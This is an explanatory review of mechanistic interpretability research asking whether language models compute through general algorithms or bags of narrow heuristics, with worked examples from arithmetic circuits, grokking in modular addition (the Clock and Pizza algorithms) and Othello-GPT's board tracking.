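# General algorithms and bags of heuristics inside language models: the mechanistic evidence

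## The question and the tools for looking inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Developers choose its architecture and training data, and training then adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good. Nobody specifies how the model should translate a sentence or subtract two numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that examines the insides of trained networks to find out how they do such things. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, trace the field to the question "How did my model solve this general class of problems?" and to an old hypothesis in deep learning, that a network can handle new inputs because it applies the same computation to many of them. The hypothesis looks right for some abilities of language models but doubtful for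 others, where researchers looked for one shared mechanism and found many narrow rules.

Given the prompt "226 − 68 =", a capable model continues with 158. It may have memorized the answer. There are 501,501 subtractions of whole numbers from 0 to 1,000 whose result is not negative. A table of their answers would be small compared with a model's billions of weights, but the training text would have to contain almost every entry.

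The model may instead combine partial rules. Suppose one rule favours every answer between 150 and 180 whenever the two numbers are roughly this far apart. Another favours answers that end in 8, because the last digits are 6 and 8. That leaves 158, 168 and 178, and a third rule, about remainders on division by three, favours 158. The model then answers 158 because that number has the most combined support, even though no single rule does the subtraction.

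Or the model may run a procedure like the one children learn: borrow, take 8 from 16, write 8, move one column to the left and repeat. This works for numbers of any length.

All of these routes lead to 158, so you can't tell from the output which one the model took. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) uses this sum as its running example and concludes that the models studied rely mostly on partial rules, though other researchers have found tidier mechanisms for addition.

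The question also matters for the risks of advanced AI. Some writers hold that general intelligence has a core, a small set of mechanisms that works on almost any problem, and that a system could acquire it all at once during training, with little warning. Others expect ability to build up skill by skill, which would leave more time to notice a dangerous skill and respond to it. The gradual view would fit better with a model made mostly of narrow rules, while the sudden view would be more plausible if the model kept reusing a few general mechanisms.

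### Heuristics and algorithms

A heuristic is a narrow learned rule that fires on a limited pattern of inputs and nudges the output, without being correct for all cases. In a bag of heuristics, many such rules act side by side and their combined votes fix the answer. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, give a formal version for a task in which a model has to pick the larger of two quantities. If g is the correct rule, then a rule f is a heuristic when there is at least one input x for which f(x) ≠ g(x). The bag is a weighted sum,

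A(x) = w₁c₁(x) + w₂c₂(x) + … + wₘcₘ(x),

where each c is a cue, such as "the left number is bigger", and each w is the weight that the cue carries.

A general algorithm is one procedure, with the same steps for every input, that is correct across a whole class of problems. The procedure can include branches. Column subtraction, for example, borrows only where necessary, and checking whether to borrow is part of the procedure. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, models an algorithm as a finite graph whose arrows carry operations on abstract data, and strictly distinguishes it from the programs that implement it. One of Seiller's examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor, which can use either repeated subtraction or the remainder of a division. Every program that implements the subtraction version also implements the remainder version, since repeated subtraction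 is one way to get a remainder, but the reverse is not true. So a network that subtracts correctly by a method not taught in schools would still run a subtraction algorithm, and two researchers may disagree about which algorithm it runs only because they describe it at different levels of detail.

Three tests help to separate a bag of heuristics from a general algorithm. The most direct checks how wide a range of inputs a single part of the network is used for. A part that responds only to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 looks like a heuristic, while a part of a general algorithm should affect every subtraction that reaches its step. This test can be misleading, because a part that handles borrowing would be inactive for many subtractions even if it belonged to a general algorithm.

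Another test is component reuse, which means that the same parts of a model causally affect its output in more than one task. If the machinery that subtracts 68 from 226 also works out how many years lie between two dates, it is unlikely to be just a set of memorized facts about subtraction prompts. The strength of this evidence depends heavily on the size of the shared parts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found that unrelated tasks use largely the same big blocks of a model, while individual neurons overlap only between closely related tasks. A big block contains thousands of neurons that may do unrelated jobs, so a shared block is weak evidence for a general mechanism.

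Another test is whether the mechanism extrapolates, meaning that it keeps working beyond the range of its training data. Column subtraction works on forty digits as well as three, while a rule about results between 150 and 180 doesn't help when the result is 15,000. Where a task has only a finite set of inputs, researchers hold some of them back from training and test the network on those. Failure to extrapolate is easier to misread than success. Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta that Nikankin and colleagues studied, receives each whole number up to 1,000 as a single symbol and larger numbers as several symbols. A procedure that works on single symbols could therefore fail above 1,000 merely because the form of the input has changed.

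### Where the terms shade into each other

These definitions are imprecise, which causes part of the disagreement in the literature. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that heuristics are the basic units of neural computation. It defines a heuristic more broadly than usual, as any "local, interpretable, and simple function" learned from the training data. In its account, each layer contains many heuristics, and later layers use their outputs. One heuristic might add 5 to the evidence for "dog" when ears and a snout are present, and another might respond to the name Michael Jordan by recording the occupation "professional basketball player". On this view, a network generalizes by combining learned heuristics in ways that the training data never showed. The post also suggests, with less confidence, that learning more heuristics and more ways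 to combine them may be enough to reach human-level AI and beyond.

That wider definition allows a heuristic to be correct on every input, so the hypothesis can fit a very wide range of mechanisms. The post acknowledges that basically any computation can be decomposed into heuristics if the bag is large enough. It also warns of a streetlight effect. Simple rules are easier to find than complex structures, so the published evidence will lean towards simple rules whatever the truth is.

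An exchange in the comments brings out how thin the line can get. The subject was shift ciphers, in which the writer moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Imagine a network with a little table of rules that turns b into a, c into b and so on. Each entry is as narrow as a rule can be. But a network that can apply the table any number of times in a row can decode every shift cipher, and the author of the post granted that a set of heuristics composed in this way might well satisfy a reader's definition of an algorithm. (Logic gates are simple functions too, and computers built from them run algorithms all day.)

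A weighted sum of heuristics can be an algorithm if the cues are precise and the weights are right. The quantity task of Sasaki and colleagues gives a numerical example, and also shows how an experiment can still distinguish such an algorithm from a bag of heuristics. Suppose a model must decide whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the numerals differ by log 110 − log 1.2 ≈ 1.96, which favours 110 cm, and the units differ by log 0.01 − log 1 = −2, which favours 1.2 m. Either cue alone is a heuristic, because it gives the wrong answer on some pairs. Adding the two gives the exact rule. Here the sum is about −0.04, so 1.2 m is larger.

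The small open model Qwen3-4B-Base appears to use coarse cues. Sasaki and colleagues fitted simple regressions to the model's preferences and checked them on close calls like this one. A regression given only the direction of each cue (which numeral is bigger, which unit is bigger) explained 76% of the variation in the preferences, while one given the exact size of both differences explained 6%. This is what a bag of heuristics should produce, and it fits the model's errors, which cluster where the two cues nearly cancel. The researchers add that their analysis does not rule out exact computation and heuristics coexisting in one model.

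### What a transformer does with the sum

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and most of the evidence about their insides depends on a few features of that design. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or numbers. Llama3-8B, for example, splits the prompt "226 − 68 =" into four tokens: "226", "−", "68" and "=". The model then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which is the starting value of the residual stream at that position.

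The residual stream is the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added, and what a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so different layers can use different directions in it to carry different information.

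Each layer contains two kinds of components. Attention heads move information from earlier token positions to the current one. Each head determines separately which position to read from and what to copy. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and each adds its result to the stream. In the sum 226 − 68, only attention can bring the two numbers and the minus sign together at the equals sign, where the model makes its prediction.

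The other kind is the feed-forward block, or MLP (for multi-layer perceptron). It works on one position at a time and consists of thousands of neurons. An MLP neuron fires on an input pattern and writes a fixed vector to the residual stream, so that the output of the whole block is

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ,

where v is the vector that belongs to a neuron and never changes after training, and a is the neuron's activation, the strength with which it fires on the present input. One neuron in Llama3-8B that Nikankin and colleagues describe fires strongly on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and its fixed vector promotes the numbers in that range. Other neurons write vectors that mean nothing as an answer but serve as input for later layers.

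After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability, and the model answers correctly if the token 158 has the highest logit.

Because everything in the stream adds up, many weak heuristics can combine to determine the output. Fifty neurons that each raise the logit of 158 a little will together raise it a lot. The same additions can also carry the intermediate results of an exact procedure from one layer to the next, so the architecture alone favours neither heuristics nor general algorithms.

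### Patching, ablation and probes

A researcher can record when a neuron fires by running the model on many prompts, but learning whether the firing has any effect requires an intervention. Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from another prompt to see what the component causes. Papers often use different names for this method, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several, including causal tracing and interchange intervention.

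*PatchLens* (2026), which explains the method to non-experts, uses two prompts about landmarks. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on the first prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the second for comparison. The experimenter then repeats the second run, replacing one activation with the corresponding one from the first. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation carried information about which landmark the prompt named. If the output doesn't change, the information was somewhere else.

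For the subtraction, Nikankin and colleagues pair "226 − 68 =" with a random counterfactual such as "21 + 17 =", whose answer is 38. They save the activations from the counterfactual, run the subtraction with a single attention head or MLP block replaced, and compute

E = ½ × [ (P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158) ],

where P is the probability of an answer before the patch and P\* the probability after it. Say the patch lifts 38 from 1% to 3% and drops 158 from 80% to 40%. The first fraction is 2, the second is 1, and the effect is 1.5. A component that plays no part in the sum scores near zero.

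The choice of the second prompt determines what the experiment tests. "21 + 17 =" differs from the subtraction in both numbers and in the operator, so a high score shows that a component is important but not what information it carries. Changing only the minus to a plus would identify the components that handle the operator. Patching one site at a time can also miss interactions between sites, as *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) shows mathematically for simplified cases.

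In ablation, a cruder method, the researcher removes a component by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many prompts, then measures how much worse the model performs. The average is often the better choice because the component's activation may never be zero in normal use, and setting it to zero may make the rest of the network fail for reasons unrelated to the task. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, also lists random values and values from other prompts as options; using values from other prompts amounts to patching.

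A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on the activations at one layer and one position, without interfering with the model, to see whether they contain some piece of information. In the arithmetic case, the probe chose among 1,000 possible answers and identified the correct one reliably only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 onwards. This narrows down where to look for the parts that produce the answer. It cannot show that the model uses the information because, as Sharkey and colleagues stress, probes detect correlations in the activations, which need not be causes of the output. For example, a probe may well find that a layer encodes whether 226 is even, although no later part of the model uses that information.

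### Circuits and faithfulness

A circuit is a small set of components and connections that accounts for a model's behaviour on a given task. Researchers usually find one by scoring every component with patching and keeping those with the highest scores. Scoring individual neurons this way takes a lot of compute, because each score requires a separate run of the model and even the fairly small models that Li and Subramani examined have between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. Li and Subramani, like many others, therefore estimate all the scores together from the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each activation.

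Once there is a candidate circuit, the obvious check is to ablate everything else. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that the circuit keeps when everything outside it is ablated. In the version that Nikankin and colleagues use,

F(c) = (NL(c) − NL(∅)) / (NL(M) − NL(∅)).

NL is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token, so it equals 1 when the correct answer has the highest logit. M is the whole model, c is the circuit on its own, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. Suppose the whole model scores 1.0, the fully ablated model scores 0.2, and the circuit alone scores 0.92. Then F = (0.92 − 0.2) / (1.0 − 0.2) = 0.72 / 0.8 = 0.9. The formula subtracts 0.2 because the circuit should get no credit for a score the model reaches even with every component ablated.

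The arithmetic circuits in Llama3-8B score 0.96 on average over the four basic operations, which is high enough to show that the search found most of the right parts. But we can't tell from the score what kind of mechanism those parts form, because a circuit with this score could implement a lookup table, a bag of heuristics or a general algorithm. Deciding between them requires working out what the individual parts compute.

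Faithfulness measures whether a circuit is sufficient, but not whether the model needs it. Necessity is slightly awkward to measure because removing any large set of parts does some damage. Li and Subramani therefore also ablate a random set of the same size and the same mix of components. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly when intact, 81% without the random set and 18% without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is (81 − 18) / 90 = 0.7. Their results show that parts can appear in the circuits for many inputs without being especially necessary. On a Boolean-logic task, the circuits for different examples contained much the same heads and blocks, yet removing these hurt the models little more than removing a random set did.

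## Modular addition in small transformers

The clearest example of a network that learned a general algorithm is a tiny transformer that does modular addition, which works like the hour hand of a clock. The sum, written (a + b) mod p, starts again from zero whenever the total reaches p. For example, five hours after 10 o'clock it is 3 o'clock, because (10 + 5) mod 12 = 3.

Addition modulo p has p × p possible input pairs. Researchers train a network on some of them and test it on the rest. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that memorizing answers does not help with unseen pairs, but a network that represents the numbers as points on a circle can use that representation to add any pair.

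### Grokking

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on tables of this kind. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the networks had no digits or ordering to work with. In the best-known run, a network was trained on half of the table for division mod 97. It got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps, but it barely improved on the other half until about step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of those right. Power and colleagues named this delayed jump from memorizing the training examples to solving unseen ones "grokking".

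The time the networks took to generalize depended heavily on the amount of training data. On a related task (combining permutations of five objects), 25–30% of the table was close to the minimum training set, and in that range removing another 1% lengthened the median time to generalize by 40–50%. With plenty of data, the delay mostly disappeared. On some tables, the networks failed to generalize at all. For x³ + xy² + y mod 97, they only memorized the training examples, even when trained on 95% of the table.

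The delay before a network generalizes is poor evidence on its own that the network has learned a general algorithm. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression. Learning what a network computes after it generalizes requires examining its internals.

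### The Clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied modular addition in a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. They set the modulus, p, to 113 and trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), it also solved nearly all of the other 70%. The method it learned is now known as the Clock.

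For example, if p = 12, the network places each number on a circle, 30° after the one before, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. These angles add up to 450°. A full turn of 360° leads back to the same point, so 450° is the same position as 90°, which is the position of 3. Therefore (7 + 8) mod 12 = 3.

The network stores an angle as two coordinates, its cosine and its sine, and gets the coordinates of the sum from two school identities:

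cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 210° and 240°, the cosine of the sum is 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the sine is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The point (0, 1) lies at 90°, which is the same angle as 210° + 240° = 450°. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, the attention heads and the MLP each do part of this calculation.

The last step scores every possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and the sum, so 3 scores cos 0° = 1. But its neighbours 2 and 4 score almost as high, at cos 30° = 0.87, and with 113 numbers on the circle the neighbours would score 0.998.

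The network solves this by using several circles at once. On a second circle, for example, each number sits 150° after the one before, so 7 is at 330°, 8 is at 120°, and their sum is again at 90°, the position of 3. On this circle, 2 and 4 score −0.87. Only 3 scores 1 on both circles, so it has the highest total, 2, when the network adds the scores. Its neighbours total 0, and the best wrong answers, 1 and 5, total 1.

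An angle on a circle of fixed period is called a Fourier feature, and the number k of full turns that a circle makes between 0 and p is its frequency. The network with p = 113 used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and its logit for an answer c is approximately

α₁₄ cos(2π·14(a + b − c)/113) + … + α₅₂ cos(2π·52(a + b − c)/113),

where each α is a fixed weight. This formula accounts for 95% of the variance in more than 1.4 million logits. The neurons fit it too: 433 of the 512 follow a single frequency closely.

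Ablations show that the network depends on these frequencies. Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies from the logits and measured the loss, which is a measure of how wrong the predicted probabilities are. Removing any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss sharply, while removing any one of the other 51 did not. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the other components had been making the predictions slightly worse. Deleting only the ten directions in the MLP's output that carry the five cosines and five sines raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing (4.73).

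This is about as strong as evidence for a general algorithm gets. The network uses the same steps to compute every sum in the table, including the 70% held out of training. Extrapolation to larger numbers is the only test that can't be applied, because the network has no symbols for 113 or above.

### Progress before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the finished algorithm, they could look for when it began to form during training. They used two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before a sudden change in behaviour. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the logits, and it falls as the Clock becomes able to do the task alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when those frequencies are removed from the logits. It stays low while the network relies on memorized answers and rises as the network comes to rely on the Clock instead.

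| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

The algorithm grew for some 8,000 epochs with almost no sign of it in the test results. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorized solution, which also produces logits for unseen sums. These outweigh the Clock's correct logits, and test performance jumps when training removes the memorized solution.

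So a sudden gain in ability can have a gradual cause, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to predict dangerous abilities. But these measures could not have served as a warning, because the researchers needed the finished network to find out which frequencies to track. They acknowledge that they had no way to predict when the jump would happen.

### Why training comes to favour the general solution

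A network that already gets every training example right would seem to have no reason to change. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, find the reason in weight decay, a penalty on large weights that developers commonly add to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (size of the weights)²

Once the network gets all the training answers right, it can still lower its prediction loss by becoming more confident, which takes larger logits and normally larger weights. Training therefore favours the circuit that produces the largest logits from the smallest weights, a property Varma and colleagues call efficiency. Suppose the memorizing circuit needs weights of size 30 to reach a certain logit and the general circuit needs 20. Their weight penalties are 450α and 200α, so the total loss falls as training shifts weight from the memorizing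 circuit to the general one. The jump in test accuracy comes late because the general circuit, though more efficient, is slower to learn.

Which circuit is more efficient depends on the size of the dataset. A memorizing circuit must store each additional training sum, while the Clock needs no extra resources to compute it. Below some critical dataset size, memorizing should be more efficient.

The theory predicted an effect nobody had reported, in which a network that has grokked goes back to memorizing if it continues training on a small enough part of its data. Varma and colleagues tested this and named the effect ungrokking. Test accuracy collapsed to nearly zero once the remaining data fell below a threshold, and the strength of the weight decay barely changed that threshold, as the theory also predicted. They also trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 sums each, slightly above the estimated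 threshold, to see whether training could end without either circuit dominating. At least six networks finished with middling test accuracy. This is weaker support for the theory, which allowed for that result but didn't require it.

The explanation is incomplete because grokking also occurs without weight decay, as it did in the million-step run of Power and colleagues. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, itself tends slightly toward small weights. This would fit the finding that grokking takes longer when weight decay is low, but it remains a conjecture. Efficiency also does not explain why the general circuit is slow to learn.

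He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, followed the process inside single neurons, using a simpler network without attention and with p = 23. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all frequencies. The frequency with the best initial combination of size and alignment between the neuron's input and output weights outgrows the rest. During memorization the other frequencies are still large, and the network fits the training data with the whole mixture. Weight decay later shrinks these other frequencies. On this account, the memorized solution is more like an early version of the general one, and less like a separate lookup table than Varma and colleagues' picture of two competing circuits suggests.

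### The Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a small change in design could lead to a different method. They trained transformers with p = 59 and, in some, fixed the attention to give every position the same weight. The networks with fixed attention also put the numbers on circles, but then seemed to take the midpoint between the two numbers instead of adding their angles.

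On a 12-hour clock, 7 and 8 add up to 3, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 225°. The numbers 1 and 2 also add up to 3, and their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 45°. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 3 fall on one line through the centre. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, which is why the algorithm is called the Pizza, and the network must determine which pair of slices contains the midpoint. This takes an operation like the absolute value, which MLP neurons can compute easily, whereas the Clock algorithm requires multiplying the inputs.

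The Pizza has a weak spot. If two numbers lie opposite each other, like 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, their midpoint is the centre of the disc, which belongs to no slice. The logits of a Pizza network should therefore shrink as the two numbers move apart on the circle:

Pizza logit = |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × Clock logit

When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in a fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%. One circle alone gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%. The Pizza method does poorly on pairs of inputs that are opposite on a circle, but pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

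Networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as the attention was gradually changed from fixed to fully trainable. Many networks fit neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the whole task had cleanly circular representations, compared with around 10% of the deeper ones. The criterion for "circular" was strict, but the finding is still a reason not to assume that every network that solves modular addition does so in the same way as one carefully studied network.

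### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of the same algorithm. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets you identify a number from its remainders. For example, if an hour on the clock has remainder 0 when divided by 3, it must be 0, 3, 6 or 9. If it also has remainder 3 when divided by 4, it must be 3, 7 or 11, so the hour is 3.

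A prime p such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors, so this method can't work exactly. McCracken and colleagues find that networks use a similar method with approximate groups. Each neuron fires for numbers that lie close together on its own circle. Each frequency groups the numbers differently, and the answer is where the groups overlap. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of p. They checked this in transformers and simpler networks of one to four layers, and in most settings they could replace the neurons with the waves fitted to them without losing accuracy.

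In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock as Zhong and colleagues described it does not arise in practice. The values that reach the MLP neurons should lie on the rim of a circle in a Clock and fill a disc in a Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined one network of each type that Zhong's team had published and found a disc in both. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same pattern.

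Although the two published types of network share a first stage, their logits differ. In the fixed-attention network, the logits depend heavily on the distance between a and b, while in the other they hardly do. In the most recent result, *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) used many different learning rules, which are methods for turning errors into weight changes, to train networks without attention. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same Fourier computation, and it was not the Pizza. Their networks received the two numbers side by side instead of added together. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues had found that this design yields logits that don't depend on distance, so the results may well be compatible.

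This dispute matters little to the choice between heuristics and general algorithms, because the Clock and the Pizza each apply the same steps to every input. Whether they count as one algorithm or two depends on how detailed the description is, as with Euclid's method.

The neuron-level findings matter more, because a general algorithm can look like a bag of heuristics when its neurons are examined one at a time. He et al. show that a single neuron's contribution to the logits is mostly unreliable, with one part that points to the right answer and the rest noise. The network combines these contributions through what they call majority voting. Neurons with the same frequency have their peaks spread evenly around the circle, so most of the noise cancels. For 7 + 8 with p = 23, this leaves a peak at 15 and two false peaks, half as high, at 14 and 16 (twice 7 and twice 8). This is an algorithm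 because the contributions follow one formula, which guarantees that the right answer gets the highest logit for every pair of numbers.

Finding hundreds of active neurons in a language model also doesn't show that they are hundreds of separate rules, because the same algorithm can be spread over different numbers of neurons. With a standard learning rule, the computation in Sager and colleagues' networks was concentrated in the equivalent of 154 out of 256 neurons. When they evened out the strength of the learning signal across neurons, it spread to the equivalent of 254. The algorithm stayed the same, and test accuracy was about two percentage points lower.

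### From one task to a language model

These networks show that ordinary training on a fraction of the cases can produce an exact, general procedure that nobody programmed. They also give researchers a specific mechanism to look for in other models. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same periodic features in an image generator that learned modular addition from pictures. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) found one addition block that handles both plain numbers and variables. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found a form of the Clock in three pretrained language models.

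These experiments can't show how often a language model will learn an exact procedure for addition. Nanda and colleagues' network trained on the same set of about 3,800 sums thousands of times and had nothing else to learn. In a language model's training data, most sums appear rarely, among a vast amount of other text, and a rule that works for the common cases may reduce the loss faster than an exact procedure would. The language model's task is also different, because ordinary addition doesn't wrap around to zero.

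The sharpness of the jump may not carry over to realistic settings either. Varma and colleagues note that their explanation depends on having no circuits between the memorizing ones and the general ones. In realistic settings, they expect many circuits with a wide range of efficiencies and learning speeds. A model could then improve through a series of partly general solutions, without grokking at any single moment.

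## How Othello-GPT tracks the board

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Like the modular addition networks, it has a single task with exact rules, so researchers can check everything it computes against the right answer. But researchers who studied its method in 2024 concluded that it relies on many local rules, much as Nikankin and colleagues concluded about arithmetic.

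Othello starts with four discs in the centre of an 8 × 8 board. A player may place a disc on an empty square only if this traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A game lasts up to 60 moves, and a disc can change colour many times.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the model on lists of moves such as "D3, E3, …". The model has eight layers and about 25 million parameters. It learned from 20 million games in which a program picked legal moves at random, so there was no strategy to learn, and the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability. The data did not include the rules or any picture of the board.

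### The board inside the model

Li, Hopkins and colleagues found that probes could read the contents of each square from the model's activations. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong, and good results required small neural networks as probes. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, traced the problem to the labels, which marked discs as black or white. The model encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"), and linear probes trained with these labels get about 99% of squares right. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later found that seven language models trained on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, also encode the board.

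Probes only detect correlations, so the more important test was to edit the encoded board. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) did this for 1,000 positions, adding a vector to the residual stream to change a disc's colour or remove the disc. It then compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. There were almost no errors, so the model does use the encoded board to predict moves. Researchers often call such an encoding a world model.

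The encoding is quite systematic. It needs 192 directions, one for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares, and Lee and colleagues could construct them all from one vector per square and one per state. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single models on two games with different rules and found that the directions for one game's board could edit the other game's board almost as well as its own. The games therefore share a format for storing the board, but this doesn't establish whether the model reuses the same components to work out what to store.

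### Many local rules

In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) studied how the model computes the board state from the moves, then uses it to determine which moves are legal.

Tracking whether a square is empty is simple because a filled square never becomes empty again. The model only has to register whether the square's name has appeared in the list of moves. The team's note *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* traces this to attention heads in layer 0 (the layers run from 0 to 7), which pass the information to later positions.

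Working out who owns a disc is harder. Another of the team's notes, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, describes one rule the model uses. If a player has just placed a disc on A4, and B4 and C4 are not blank, the model shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". These squares lie in a straight line from A4, so a disc on A4 often captures them. The rule depends on a single neuron in layer 1. One neuron in layer 0 activates it when a disc lands on A4, and another suppresses it if B4 is blank.

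But a disc on A4 may capture discs in a different direction, and B4 or C4 can then still be "mine". So the neuron misfired in seven of the 50 games the team examined. Later layers corrected the encoded board by layer 4 each time.

The rule is also only a small part of the mechanism. In the position where the team found it, the encoding of C4 moved from about even odds to "theirs" within one layer. The neuron contributed 37% of that shift, and the disc on A4 accounted for about 60% of the neuron's activation, so the rule explains roughly 0.37 × 0.6 = 22% of the shift. The team conjectured that the model combines a great many such rules, which goes far beyond the one example they worked through.

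The evidence about legal moves is broader. There are 1,036 patterns that make a move legal, each a line of opposing discs with an empty square at one end and the player's own disc at the other. Lin and colleagues looked for neurons that fire when the board contains any of a group of patterns that all allow the same move. They scored each neuron by

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of its firings that are correct and R is the share of relevant boards on which it fires. They found 610 neurons with an F1 above 0.99. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 alone covered 75.2% of the patterns.

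Removing one of these neurons usually had little effect. In layers 3 to 6, it lowered the probability of the neuron's move by 1.5% on average. There are about ten pattern neurons for every playable square, so the others may compensate. In layer 7, removing a neuron raised the probability by 15% on average, so the neurons there suppress their moves, perhaps to even out the probabilities of the legal moves. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which is useful because corners, for example, are rarely playable early in a game.

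The A4 rule is strictly a heuristic, because it is sometimes wrong. But a pattern that makes a move legal does so on every board, so a perfect set of detectors for all 1,036 patterns would implement the exact rule for legal moves. As with modular addition, an algorithm can look like many unrelated rules when neurons are examined one at a time. A commenter on the post suggested that a collection of rules may count as an algorithm if a short description can generate them all. The legality patterns have such a description, but nobody has produced one for the rules that track ownership.

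The model's errors fit the idea of a bag of heuristics. Its top prediction is illegal about 0.01% of the time, whereas a simple Othello program would never make an illegal move. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability the model gives to illegal moves grows during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. But a network that ran an exact procedure imprecisely could also make mistakes. Lin and colleagues proposed that later work test whether the errors cluster in rare positions that the heuristics handle badly, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

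### How many neurons follow rules

Singh, Wen and colleagues automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). Their team included two of the researchers behind the 2024 study. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, which predicts how strongly the neuron fires from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%).

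When Singh and colleagues replaced these rule-based neurons with the trees' predictions, the model still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the neurons instead sharply reduced its accuracy, especially when the neurons were in layers 5 and 6. They also removed only the neurons for one pattern, such as a diagonal that makes a certain move legal. The move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 29% of positions with that pattern, compared with 9% of positions where a different line made the same move legal. So the neurons are fairly specific to their patterns, but the move usually kept more than a tenth of its probability without them, and Singh and colleagues concluded that other mechanisms must contribute.

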